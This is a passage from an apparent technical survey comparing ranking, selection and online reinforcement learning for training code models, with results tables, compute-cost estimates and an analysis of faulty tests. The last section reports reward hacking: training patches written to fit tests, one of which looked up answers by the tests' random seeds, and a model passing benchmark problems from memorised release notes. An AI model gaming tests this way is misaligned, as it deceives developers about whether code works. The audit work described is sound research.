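| Policy | Start | Own programs | DeepSeek, 1.3B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Codestral, 22B | DeepSeek, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 | 76.8% | 79.3% | 78.4% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 71.8% | 76.2% | 76.0% | 75.2% | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| Magicoder-DS | 66.1% | 70.9% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 68.3% | 67.0% |
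| Magicoder-S-DS | 71.9% | 76.0% | 75.8% | 75.3% | 74.1% | 73.8% |

Each policy did best when trained on its own programs, but programs from other models also improved every policy. The average gain across the four policies was 4.0 points with their own programs, 3.0 with programs from the smallest of the other models and 1.8 with programs from the largest. Some of the individual gaps are only 0.2 points, which is too small to interpret without repeated runs. Still, programs from a stronger model were clearly no better for this kind of training.

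In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-Coder with KTO on a Qwen model's programs instead of its own. Its score on LiveCodeBench fell from 12.7% to 11.2%, while its score on HumanEval rose slightly, from 79.3% to 80.5%. One likely reason for the drop is that another model's failures are often mistakes the policy wouldn't make, so training against them corrects little. The paper's authors also suggest that the log-ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's is a noisy signal on text that neither model would normally write.

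### When imitation beats comparison

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, found that fine-tuning on the preferred programs alone beat DPO, the opposite of Miao and colleagues' result. They collected solutions to APPS problems from people and from three models with 32 to 34 billion parameters. They built 3,868 pairs of a better and a worse program from these solutions and trained six smaller models on the pairs. The table gives pass@5 on 500 held-out problems.

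| Model | Start | Fine-tuning | DPO | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 1.4% | 6.2% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | 8.6% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 9.4% | 14.8% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 17.8% | 22.0% | 18.6% | 22.0% |
| Magicoder, 6.7B | 16.0% | 22.0% | 18.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |

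Yin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is enough for correctness because tests can identify a right answer, whereas DPO is useful for goals such as speed, where a program better than the preferred one may exist. That can't fully explain the results, because Miao and colleagues also trained for correctness and DPO still outperformed fine-tuning. The source of the programs explains both results better. A small model can learn a lot by imitating solutions from people and larger models that it couldn't write itself, but its own passing programs contain little that is new to it.

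Yin and colleagues also tracked probabilities during training on code. Under DPO, the preferred program's probability fell along with the rejected one's, even after fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues had produced the same effect, called likelihood displacement, with one-word answers. None of Yin and colleagues' pairs came from the policy being trained, so it remains open whether a policy's own pairs cause the same drop.

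### How this fits with RRTF's teacher

RRTF takes its preferred programs from a teacher, which seems to conflict with the case for training on a policy's own samples. The better choice depends heavily on how much stronger the teacher is. Wei and colleagues had five base models generate training data, then fine-tuned them on their own data or another model's. Each of the four lower-ranked models did better on its own data than on data from the model just above it in initial score, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. But the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2, which started at 27.4% on HumanEval+, reached 35.4% on its own data and 42.1% on data from the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder. Each model had written its own tasks, so the datasets differed in tasks as well as answers.

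PanGu-Coder2 was closer to the second case, since its base model was weak and RRTF kept only problems on which the teacher did at least as well. RRTF's fine-tuning term also trains the policy directly on the teacher's program, instead of only training it to prefer that program to another. The swapped-data experiments with DPO and KTO are therefore weak evidence about a loss with that term.

A policy can also learn from a teacher first and from its own samples later. Magicoder, one of PLUM's policies, had already been fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers to the same collection of instructions. Training Magicoder-DS on its own programs with KTO then added 4.8 points, PLUM's largest average gain on those instructions. RRTF trains on both sources at once, but it leaves out comparisons between the policy's own successes and failures, which gave the best results in PLUM.

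Testing can also make a weaker model's answers about as useful for training as a stronger model's untested ones. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the instructions that CodeQwen1.5 had written, and did not test its answers. CodeQwen1.5 scored 65.9% on HumanEval+ when trained on GPT-4o's answers and 67.1% when trained on its own tested answers, a difference of two problems.

### Some failures are poor teachers

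By default, PLUM filters out non-running programs before training. To check this choice, Zhang, Diao and colleagues used only non-running programs as the rejected examples and kept the passing ones unchanged. This gave worse results in most cases, and some models scored lower than they had before training. A program that doesn't run may differ from a working one only in a bracket or a missing import, so it reveals little about the algorithm, and an instruction-tuned model rarely needs to learn that code should parse.

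RRTF's gap weights give the most weight to misranked programs that don't compile. PLUM's result suggests reversing these weights, at least for models that rarely write broken code.

Training on artificial mistakes did even more harm. PLUM took a policy's passing programs and automatically altered them by swapping arguments, changing operators or shifting loop limits by one. When these altered programs served as the rejected examples, all four policies ended 0.3 to 4.9 points below their starting scores. Likelihood displacement is a possible cause, because an altered program is nearly identical to the correct one. The published procedure also checks only the syntax of the altered programs, so some of them may still have been correct.

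Emphasising failures too strongly doesn't help either. Nechnech and colleagues gave failing programs 2.5 times their normal weight in the whole-program part of their loss. The HumanEval score didn't change, but the LiveCodeBench score fell from 12.7% to 4.9%.

The choice of problems also matters. When PLUM replaced everyday coding instructions with CodeContests problems, two Magicoder models showed no gain on HumanEval and MBPP. They didn't collapse, whereas Xu and colleagues' offline DPO model had collapsed after training on the solutions supplied with CodeContests. Repeating PLUM with fresh samples added between 0 and 1.6 points on a set of 180 LeetCode problems, or at most three problems.

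### Learning from recorded submissions

The easiest candidates to obtain are programs that somebody has already written and tested. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) trained six base models on 8,321 Python submissions to 609 problems from CodeNet, a public archive of submissions to programming sites that records the outcome of each. They did not sample or run any programs during training.

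Each group of four submissions to a problem contained at least one correct and one incorrect program. The reward was 1 for a full pass, −0.1 for a failed test, −0.5 for a runtime error or timeout and −1 for a compile error. The team subtracted from each reward the average of the other three, then rescaled the results within the group, which gives the same advantage as GRPO. In a group with one submission at each reward level, the advantages are +1.56, +0.07, −0.48 and −1.15, so training very slightly reinforces the program that fails a test. The loss multiplies each advantage by the program's log-probability, with no clipping or KL penalty.

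The table shows MBPP scores, in percent, at the learning rate that worked best for each model.

| Model | Start | Epoch 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.5B | 0 | 0 | 17 | 46 | 48 | 38 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 13 | 14 | 54 | 26 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 29 | 34 | 17 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | 56 | 56 | 56 | 55 | 56 | 57 | 57 | 56 | 57 |

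Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters rose from 64% to 79% after one epoch, then fell to 0% by the tenth. CodeLlama peaked at 9%. Ten epochs took between 35 minutes and about six and a half hours on a single GPU. Anand and colleagues didn't run online training for comparison, so they didn't measure how much time their method saves.

The largest gains overstate how much training improved the model's coding ability. *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 36.2% on MBPP before training, rather than the later study's 0%, and 39.4% after the best training run. In the later study's examples, the untrained model repeats the question and then writes gibberish, so training mostly taught it to respond with a program. Chance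 also affects the results, since a second run of the same model with the same settings peaked at 42% instead of 48%.

The 7-billion-parameter model's 15-point gain is harder to dismiss, because both papers report a starting score of about 64%. But in the earlier paper, which trained only a small set of added weights, the model didn't improve on MBPP.

### Why training collapsed

The collapse depended on the learning rate. Rates of $2\times10^{-6}$ or less changed little, while rates between $10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$ usually led to a gain and then a collapse. The variance of the advantages stayed constant, so it can't be the cause. The variance of the recorded tokens' log-probabilities stayed below 0.12 at the lowest rates but exceeded 3,000 in two of the runs that fell to zero.

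Anand and colleagues also measured the gap between the model's highest token score and the score of the token in the recorded program. The gap was near zero at first, which means the recorded programs resembled what the models would have written. It then widened for both correct and incorrect programs, usually faster for incorrect ones. The researchers consider the widening gap on incorrect programs a main cause of collapse.

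Theory predicts this collapse for a loss that can lower a failing program's log-probability without limit. Every epoch reuses the same failing programs and pushes their log-probabilities down just as hard, even after the policy has stopped writing anything like them. In online training, such programs would disappear from the samples. DPO and KTO weaken the push as the log-ratio moves in the right direction, RRHF stops pushing once the candidates are in the right order, and PPO limits the push by clipping. The collapse is therefore a reason for caution about using an unclipped policy-gradient loss on old samples, but ranking losses need not have the same problem. Anand and colleagues didn't train on correct submissions alone or add clipping, either of which would have tested this explanation.

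Their practical remedy is to stop training early. They also tried replacing the training submissions with new ones for the same problems. Starting from the 42% checkpoint, the small Qwen model reached 46%, and the gap returned to near zero at the start of the new run. A second replacement brought no further gain, and even the gain from the first was smaller than the difference between the two original runs.

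Wu and colleagues compared these losses with supervised fine-tuning on CodeNet. On introductory problems in a version of APPS, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 9.2% after fine-tuning and 7.7% after training with GRPO's advantages. On competition problems, fine-tuning left its score unchanged at 1.4%, while training that also used failures raised it to 2.7%.

The smallest model benefited more from imitation than from correction. It barely improved with GRPO's advantages, but replacing each advantage $A$ with $e^A$ worked about as well as fine-tuning. This makes every weight positive, so the model learns to imitate correct programs strongly and incorrect ones weakly, and is never trained to avoid any program.

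### Credit for parts of a program

A pass/fail label treats a program with one wrong line like one that is wrong throughout. Nechnech and colleagues addressed this by testing each function separately. Their method, Step-KTOder, works as follows:

1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrites a correct solution as several functions and writes tests for each.
2. The policy receives the outline with the function bodies removed and fills it in eight times.
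3. Each function the policy wrote replaces its counterpart in the correct program and runs against its own tests. The whole program also runs against the problem's original tests.

The loss adds a KTO term for each tested function to the usual term for the whole program:

$$L = L_{\text{program}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{tested}} L_{\text{function }i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of functions, and each function's log-ratio covers only its own tokens. If a program has three correct functions and one faulty one, ordinary KTO makes all four less likely. The extra terms push the probability of the three correct functions back up and that of the faulty one further down.

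The labels locate faults. Replacing the functions that had failed their own tests with correct versions made 74.9% of the failing programs pass. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed repaired 1.2%.

The effect on the trained models was much smaller. DPO, KTO and Step-KTOder drew on the same pool of candidates. The table gives scores on LiveCodeBench and on the hard part of BigCodeBench, a set of 148 practical tasks that rely on software libraries.

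| Model | Benchmark | Start | DPO | KTO | Step-KTOder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | BigCodeBench Hard | 5.4% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| | LiveCodeBench | 5.2% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | BigCodeBench Hard | 10.1% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 12.8% |
| | LiveCodeBench | 10.0% | 11.2% | 11.6% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | BigCodeBench Hard | 10.8% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 12.8% |
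| | LiveCodeBench | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 13.1% |

Step-KTOder solved two more BigCodeBench Hard tasks than DPO with each model. DPO also had less training data, because it can use a problem only if the policy wrote both a passing and a failing program for it. The comparison with KTO better isolates the effect of the function labels. Nechnech and colleagues repeated it with three random seeds on the 3-billion-parameter model, and Step-KTOder scored higher with every seed on both benchmarks, by an average of about 1.5 points. On HumanEval and MBPP, the two methods scored nearly the same.

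Most of the benefit came from cases in which the two kinds of label disagreed. In one, a task-scheduling program passed the problem's tests even though one of its functions returned too low a value for some inputs. When training ignored such disagreements, the 3-billion-parameter model only matched KTO's score on BigCodeBench Hard and was only slightly higher on LiveCodeBench. Function tests therefore helped more by finding errors that the original tests had missed than by identifying which functions caused known failures. With function labels but no whole-program term, the score on BigCodeBench Hard was 10.0%, no better than before training.

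## What the methods cost

Ranking and selection have mostly performed worse on code than well-tuned online training, so the case for them depends on how much memory and computation they save. Training requires memory for the networks and computation to generate programs, run tests, take gradient steps, and do trial runs to find good settings. Because ranking has no critic, it uses less memory and gradient computation than PPO, but it saves little compared with GRPO. It saves computation on generation and testing only if the developer samples fewer programs or wastes less machine time while sampling them. Trial runs need less computation with ranking because they can all use the same stored programs.

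### Memory

Full fine-tuning commonly takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. At that rate, a policy with 15 billion parameters, the size of PanGu-Coder2, takes 240 GB. A frozen network of the same size stores only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter, and takes 30 GB.

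PPO also has to train its critic. The table assumes that the critic and every other network are as large as the policy.

| Method | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF, RRTF or RFT | 240 GB | none | 240 GB |
| DPO | 240 GB | 0 or 30 GB | 240–270 GB |
| GRPO, tests | 240 GB | 0 or 30 GB | 240–270 GB |
| PPO, tests | 480 GB | 30 GB | 510 GB |
| PPO, learned reward model | 480 GB | 60 GB | 540 GB |

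DPO needs its reference model's probabilities, but on a fixed dataset the developer can compute them once, store them and unload the model. Ranking needs at least three 80 GB GPUs, PPO with tests needs seven, and GRPO needs three or four. When Shen and colleagues proposed ranking for code in 2023, halving PPO's memory use was a strong argument for it. Ranking saves at most 30 GB compared with GRPO, by removing the reference model, and many GRPO runs don't use a reference model.

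These totals leave out working memory, and ranking can use more of it than PPO. RRHF's loss compares all the answers to a prompt, so a straightforward implementation must process them together. Yuan and colleagues list this as a limitation because it uses more GPU resources per prompt than PPO. They fitted only one prompt at a time on each GPU, even with answers cut off at 192 tokens, which is short for a program. RRTF has less of this problem because it compares only two programs per problem.

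Online methods also need memory for generation. Many systems use the same GPUs for generating and training, and move data in and out of main memory when they switch. Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, found that switching took only 0.2% to 3.6% of GPU time.

The gap also shrinks when the critic is just an extra output layer on the policy, which adds little memory, or when developers train only a small part of the network. With low-rank adaptation, most weights stay frozen and need no gradients or optimiser data. *RLPF* describes using this method to train a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO on a single machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. Full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter would have needed 512 GB of the machine's 640 GB, before counting working memory.

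### RRHF's training time

Yuan and colleagues reported that RRHF took 8 to 12 hours on eight A100 GPUs with a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Sampling and training each took 4 to 6 hours. When they sampled from the current model during training instead, a run took about 30 hours.

The 30-hour figure is for an online version of RRHF, not for PPO, whose running time was not reported. It includes the time spent sampling during training, but no time for a critic. Much of it may have gone to repeated sampling. If the online run drew new answers in each of its three epochs, sampling would have taken 12 to 18 hours even at the offline speed.

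Sampling can take much less than half the time. Liu and colleagues drew 64 answers per prompt for statistical rejection sampling, and sampling and ranking together took less than 10% of the training time. They were training a small model to write summaries and chat replies, and they sampled only once but could train for several epochs. Sampling would take a larger share of the time with a large model that writes long programs.

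### When both methods draw the same number of samples

Chaudhry's comparison of RFT and GRPO on counting puzzles gives the most detailed budget. On the easy and mixed problem sets, both methods sampled 19,200 solutions per run. The table lists samples, tokens and updates per run, while GPU-hours cover three runs on H100 GPUs.

| Problems | Method | Solutions used | Training tokens | Updates | GPU-hours |
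|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | RFT | 7,961 | 15.9 million | 1,992 | 7.0 |
| Mixed | GRPO | 19,200 | 23.0 million | 300 | 27.1 |
| Easy | RFT | 13,834 | 47.2 million | 6,920 | 21.3 |
| Easy | GRPO | 19,200 | 12.4 million | 300 | 15.5 |

The number of updates is a poor measure of compute, because GRPO processed about ten times as many tokens per update as RFT on the mixed set. On the easy problems, RFT trained on almost four times as many tokens as GRPO. Most solutions to those problems were correct, so RFT kept most of them and trained on each eight times, while GRPO used each solution once.

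RFT took 7.0 hours on the mixed problems and GRPO took 27.1, but only GRPO's figure includes sampling. Chaudhry doesn't give a separate figure for RFT's sampling, but it can be roughly estimated by assuming that GRPO's training step processed tokens as fast as RFT's, at 6.8 million per hour. Training would then account for 10 of GRPO's 27 hours, leaving 17 hours for generating three sets of 19,200 solutions, or 5.7 hours per set. With the same amount of sampling, a single RFT run would take about 8 hours, against 9 for GRPO, so RFT would save little time. GRPO also produced the more accurate model.

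RFT's main advantage was that its samples could be reused. Chaudhry drew one set of solutions for the mixed problems and used it for eleven training runs. Nine were for choosing the settings, and one of those also served as a final run, along with the other two. GRPO had to generate 19,200 new solutions for each run.

That matters most for tuning. The eight rejected RFT settings on the mixed set took 22.1 GPU-hours. Chaudhry used a ready-made recipe for GRPO, but eight more GRPO runs would have taken about 72 GPU-hours. With tuning and evaluation included, the totals were almost equal, at 31.0 GPU-hours for RFT and 32.0 for GRPO. A developer who has to find settings for both methods would probably save more GPU time with RFT, but may save none if there is a good GRPO recipe to copy.

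### Generation takes longer than testing

Checking code takes more compute than checking counting puzzles because the programs have to be run. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed GRPO training of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 32 GPUs, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. On code, generating answers took 66% of the time, testing them took 13%, and the training step took 21%.

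Other measurements agree that generation dominates:

- He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, found that generation took 84% of the time for a 32-billion-parameter code model with the same length limit. At 32,000 tokens or more, the share exceeded 95%.
- *Dockerless* (2026) gives times for software-engineering agents. An attempt took 2,308 seconds on average, while scoring it took between 41 and 180 seconds. The slowest scoring method was another agent that inspects the repository instead of running tests, and even that took only 7.2% of the total.

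These figures weaken Shen and colleagues' objection that running tests makes online training too slow. By Gao and colleagues' figures, removing testing would make training only about 15% faster. Removing the critic also has a modest effect on time. If PPO's critic took as long to train as the policy, it would add another 21 units to GRPO's 100. Dropping it would then cut PPO's time by about a sixth, though it would halve the memory for trained networks.

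Individual tests are usually quick. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 0.088 seconds per test on programming-contest problems. At that speed, running 1,024 programs on 20 tests each takes about 30 minutes of processor time, or about half a minute on 64 cores.

Programs that never finish take far more processor time to test. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, about 5% of cases hit the 30-second limit per test. If 51 of those 1,024 programs each hit it once, they would add 26 minutes of processor time and almost double the total. Once they had shortened generation, such delays raised testing to nearly 22% of training time. Gao and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each test, at 1.5 times the running time of the slowest correct program so far, but never below 2 seconds or above 30.

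Tests that measure speed require more resources because they need larger inputs and processors free from interference. The slowest 1% of the speed tests generated by Chambon and colleagues took at least 3.7 seconds. When they ran programs on the training machines, competition with generation changed the speed ranking of identical code by an average of 41 percentage points, so they moved testing to a separate cluster of processors. Mikasa, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning*, also ran the generated programs on separate machines. *RLPF*, which likewise rewards speed, identifies generation and program execution as the two most resource-intensive steps and recommends comparing elapsed time instead of token counts.

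### What sampling in advance saves

Offline training takes less time than online training if the developer reuses one set of samples, as the time shares from Gao and colleagues illustrate. Suppose one pass through the problems takes 66 units of time for generation, 13 for testing and 21 for training. Three online passes take 300 units. A developer who samples and tests once, then trains on the results three times, uses 66 + 13 + 63 = 142 units, less than half. But if the developer draws three times as many programs in advance to match the online run, the total is 300 again. Selection may still save some training time by discarding failures.

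Offline methods can sample more programs than online ones, as RFT and DPO did compared with GRPO in Zhan and colleagues' code-repair experiment. Training on recorded submissions, as Anand and colleagues did, requires no sampling.

Even with equal sampling, offline generation can use GPUs more efficiently. Programs vary widely in length, and in ordinary online training every GPU has to wait for the longest answer before the model can be updated. In one training step that He and colleagues monitored, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. GPUs also work less efficiently as answers finish, because each step of generation requires loading the whole model, however few answers remain.

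A developer who generates and tests candidates offline, before training, can put all the problems in one queue and give each GPU a new one whenever it has room. The GPUs wait for the last long answers only once, at the end of the job, instead of at every update. Training then never has to wait for generation or tests.

Jacob and colleagues measured this waiting while training Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7 billion parameters, to write database queries. Idle GPUs and inefficient generation took up 21% of GPU time on one set of hardware and 40% on another. Eliminating all waste, including switching, would have made training 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. Offline sampling could not speed up training in this setting by more than that without drawing fewer programs.

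### How online training has narrowed the gap

Asynchronous training removes much of the same waiting because some GPUs keep generating while others update the model. The drawback is that some training samples come from an older version of the model. *CTRL* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a staleness bound, which limits how many versions behind a sample may be.

The simplest version trains on one batch while generating the next, so samples are one update old. Fully asynchronous systems go further, and some interrupt unfinished answers to load new weights and then continue, so one program can contain tokens from several versions of the model. He et al. note that these systems must reprocess the text written so far after each weight change, which uses up some of the time they save.

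Slightly old answers seem to be about as good as fresh ones. In training logs covering 365,120 answers, *DORA* (2026) reports a pass rate of 58.9% for answers from the current model and 55.6% for answers one version old. Most of that difference came from problem difficulty, because hard problems produce longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the model changes. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap almost disappeared. This comparison does not show whether training on the older answers was equally stable.

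Researchers disagree mainly about how asynchronous training affects stability. Gao and colleagues warn that it often lowers accuracy, while He and colleagues consider a delay of one update safe but longer delays risky. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) therefore treats the benefit of asynchronous training as dependent on both GPU use and stable learning. Samples age while the model generates them and while they wait for training, so its method discards those that are too old. This keeps training stable but wastes the computation used to generate them.

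Developers can also reduce waiting without using old samples. Jacob and colleagues start computing gradients on finished answers while other GPUs are still generating, but wait for every answer before updating the model. This made training up to 1.36 times as fast. Gao and colleagues start 25% more problems than they need, keep the first to finish, and save the slow ones for occasional batches of long answers. Together with their other changes, this made training 2.0 to 2.6 times as fast on a mixture of mathematics, code and other questions. Jacob and colleagues object that Gao and colleagues' method changes which samples the model trains on together, although Gao and colleagues found almost identical accuracy.

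Online training can also reuse stored answers. He et al. found that 75% to 95% of the tokens in an answer could be reused from the model's previous answer to the same problem. Their system proposes stretches of the old answer, and the current model checks several tokens at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. The current model still determines every token, so the samples don't become stale. Together with better scheduling, this made training up to 2.6 times as fast.

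### The missing cost comparison

Ranking also saves engineering work, which GPU-hours don't measure. Yuan and colleagues counted only about 30 more lines of code for RRHF than for supervised fine-tuning. An online system has to coordinate generation, testing and training, and its developers have more settings to choose. The savings in engineering work may matter more to a small team than the computing bill, but none of these studies measured them.

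Combining offline and online training may cost less than using either alone. *Selective Left-Shift* (Samaraweera, Supun and Perera, 2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model repair its own programs offline until they passed the tests, fine-tuned it on the results, and then trained it online with GRPO. The paper used Julia and Ballerina, which have little training data. An untrained model makes so many syntax errors in these languages that online training rarely produces a success to reward. The paper reports better results for Julia than the previous best method, at a sixth of the cost. It also selected problems by difficulty, so the saving can't be credited to offline sampling alone.

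None of these studies trained the same code model with ranking and with PPO or GRPO and compared the total resources needed to reach the same pass rate. Chaudhry's study comes closest, but it used puzzles instead of code. RFT also never reached GRPO's accuracy there, so even the study's complete budget can't show what resources the two methods would have needed for equal accuracy.

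## When the tests are wrong

Selection, ranking and online learning with test rewards all treat a program as correct if it passes the tests. But some wrong programs pass real test suites, which are known as false passes, and some correct programs fail. A false pass in the training data teaches the policy to write a wrong program, and false passes make up a larger share of the kept programs on harder problems.

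### How false passes enter the training data

Let $p$ now be the share of the policy's programs that are truly correct, and $f$ the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. If the tests accept every correct program, the wrong share of the kept set is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,f}{p+(1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose the tests accept 5% of wrong programs. If the policy solves a problem 20% of the time, 100 samples yield on average 20 correct programs and 4 wrong ones that pass, so 17% of the kept programs are wrong. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, 100 samples yield on average 2 correct programs and 4.9 wrong ones that pass, so 71% of the kept programs are wrong.

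| Policy solves the problem | Tests accept 1% of wrong programs | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 4% | 17% | 44% |
| 2% | 33% | 71% | 91% |

Hard problems, where training could help most, therefore supply the worst data. Limiting the number of passing programs kept per problem stops easy problems from filling the training set, but it also gives hard problems more weight. If the developer pools every passing program from the 20% and 2% problems above, 29% of the programs in the set are wrong. Keeping one passing program from each problem raises the expected share to 44%. GRPO has a similar weakness because it gives a lone pass in a group a large advantage, whether or not the program is correct.

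Wrongly rejected programs cause more trouble on easy problems. If the policy solves a problem 80% of the time and the tests reject 10% of correct programs, about 30% of the rejected programs are correct. RFT ignores these programs and loses only some data, but DPO and GRPO train the policy to avoid them.

### How often tests are wrong

HumanEval+ gives a rough estimate of the false-pass rate because it has dozens of times more tests for HumanEval's problems. The first two columns below show the starting scores Miao and colleagues reported for their three models. The last two columns follow from those scores if HumanEval+ is always right.

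| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Passing programs that are wrong | Wrong programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, 7B | 39.0% | 32.3% | 17% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 76.8% | 70.7% | 8% | 21% |
| CodeQwen1.5, 7B | 82.9% | 77.4% | 7% | 24% |

A false-pass rate of 5% is optimistic for a suite of about eight tests. The actual rate is higher for the better models, probably because their mistakes are subtler.

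Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for false passes in data that developers had already used for training. One set, from the SWE-smith project, has 5,016 software-engineering trajectories, each kept because its final code passed the tests. Rajan took 873 of the resulting patches, all with different text from the reference fix, and ran each alongside that fix. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on an input that the task description covered. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering. With no person checking the labels, a language model judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong, and a second model's review gave a plausible range of 6.4% to 10.5%.

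The same procedure gave 5.4% for trajectories from R2E-Gym, another public training set, and 2.3% for a sample of NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. Some of the wrong patches were incomplete repairs. Others were written to fit the tests, including one that recognised the tests' random seeds and looked up the answers in a table.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another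 18.8%, the tests checked features that were not in the description.

The 59.4% rate applies only to the audited problems, which were chosen because they were difficult for the model. The flawed problems the audit found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. In training, such a problem would usually yield no passing programs, and any that passed could come from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included memorized information from the release notes that named the required parameter.

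### Having a strong model write the tests

Better tests can improve the trained model. In *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), a language model writes tests for contest problems. On average, these tests raised precision (the share of accepted programs that were correct) by 11.2 points and recall (the share of correct programs that were accepted) by 11.0 points. Models trained on them with reinforcement learning also performed better. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) starts from faulty programs and builds tests that expose them. These tests and a graded reward together raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's LiveCodeBench score by 3 points over the baselines. But the effect may be small on easy tasks. Rajan cites a preregistered GRPO experiment on MBPP in which leaky tests changed the held-out score by only 0.20 points.

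Many coding instructions come with no tests at all. For PLUM, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to create them:

1. GPT-4 analyses the instruction and writes a reference solution, starter code and a set of tests.
2. The reference solution runs against the tests. If it fails, both are discarded.
3. The policy's own programs run against the surviving tests, of which there are three to five per instruction on average.

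The second step kept only 64% of the solution-and-test pairs from one instruction collection, and 46% and 42% from two others. It catches a miscalculated expected output, but not a misunderstanding of the instruction that affects both the solution and the tests. The resulting labels were good enough for KTO to improve all six of PLUM's models, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the tests were valid.

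Model-written tests need checking against a trusted solution even when the model is newer. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write extra tests to reject patches known to be wrong, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct patch. A language model then judged whether each test would reject the wrong patch it targeted. When Rajan ran the tests, only 31 of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked were right.

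### Letting solutions vote on the answer

Language models have difficulty predicting what a program should output, so Jiao and colleagues set each test's expected output by a vote among sampled solutions. When GPT-4o wrote the solutions, 82.4% of the tests agreed with a known correct program, compared with 62.7% when the 7-billion-parameter policy wrote them. With ten tests per problem and independent errors, the policy's tests would all be right less than 1% of the time. The true figure should be higher because errors probably cluster on hard problems. Jiao and colleagues didn't require programs to pass every test because that would still reject many correct ones.

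| Tests used to build the pairs | Tests per problem | APPS | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | – | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Supplied with APPS | 5.2 | 16.9% | 22.9% |
| Voted on by the policy's solutions | 9.9 | 17.4% | 23.4% |
| Voted on, at most as many as APPS supplies | up to 5.2 | 14.8% | 21.1% |

Although more than a third of the voted tests were wrong, they did at least as well as the supplied ones. Their half-point leads are too small to establish an advantage. The effect of using fewer tests is clearer, since the model then ended below its starting score (last row). Jiao and colleagues suggest that having more tests helps by catching wrong programs that fail only on unusual inputs.

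Voting works best when the policy is already fairly reliable. On a problem it solves 2% of the time, the correct output wins only if the wrong programs produce different outputs. If they share a mistake, the vote makes the resulting output the expected answer, and training reinforces the mistake.

### Scoring programs and tests together

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodeDPO*, have a model write 15 programs for each problem, along with a set of tests, and assume that neither is reliable. A program earns more credit for passing a credible test, and a test becomes more credible when good programs pass it. Let $s_i$ be the score of program $i$ and $w_j$ the score of test $j$, all starting at 1, and let $L_{ij}$ be 1 if program $i$ passes test $j$ and 0 otherwise. Each round computes

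$$s_i \leftarrow (1-d)\,s_i + d\sum_j L_{ij}\,w_j, \qquad w_j \leftarrow (1-d)\,w_j + d\sum_i L_{ij}\,s_i,$$

using the previous round's scores on the right. The method runs ten rounds with $d = 0.85$.

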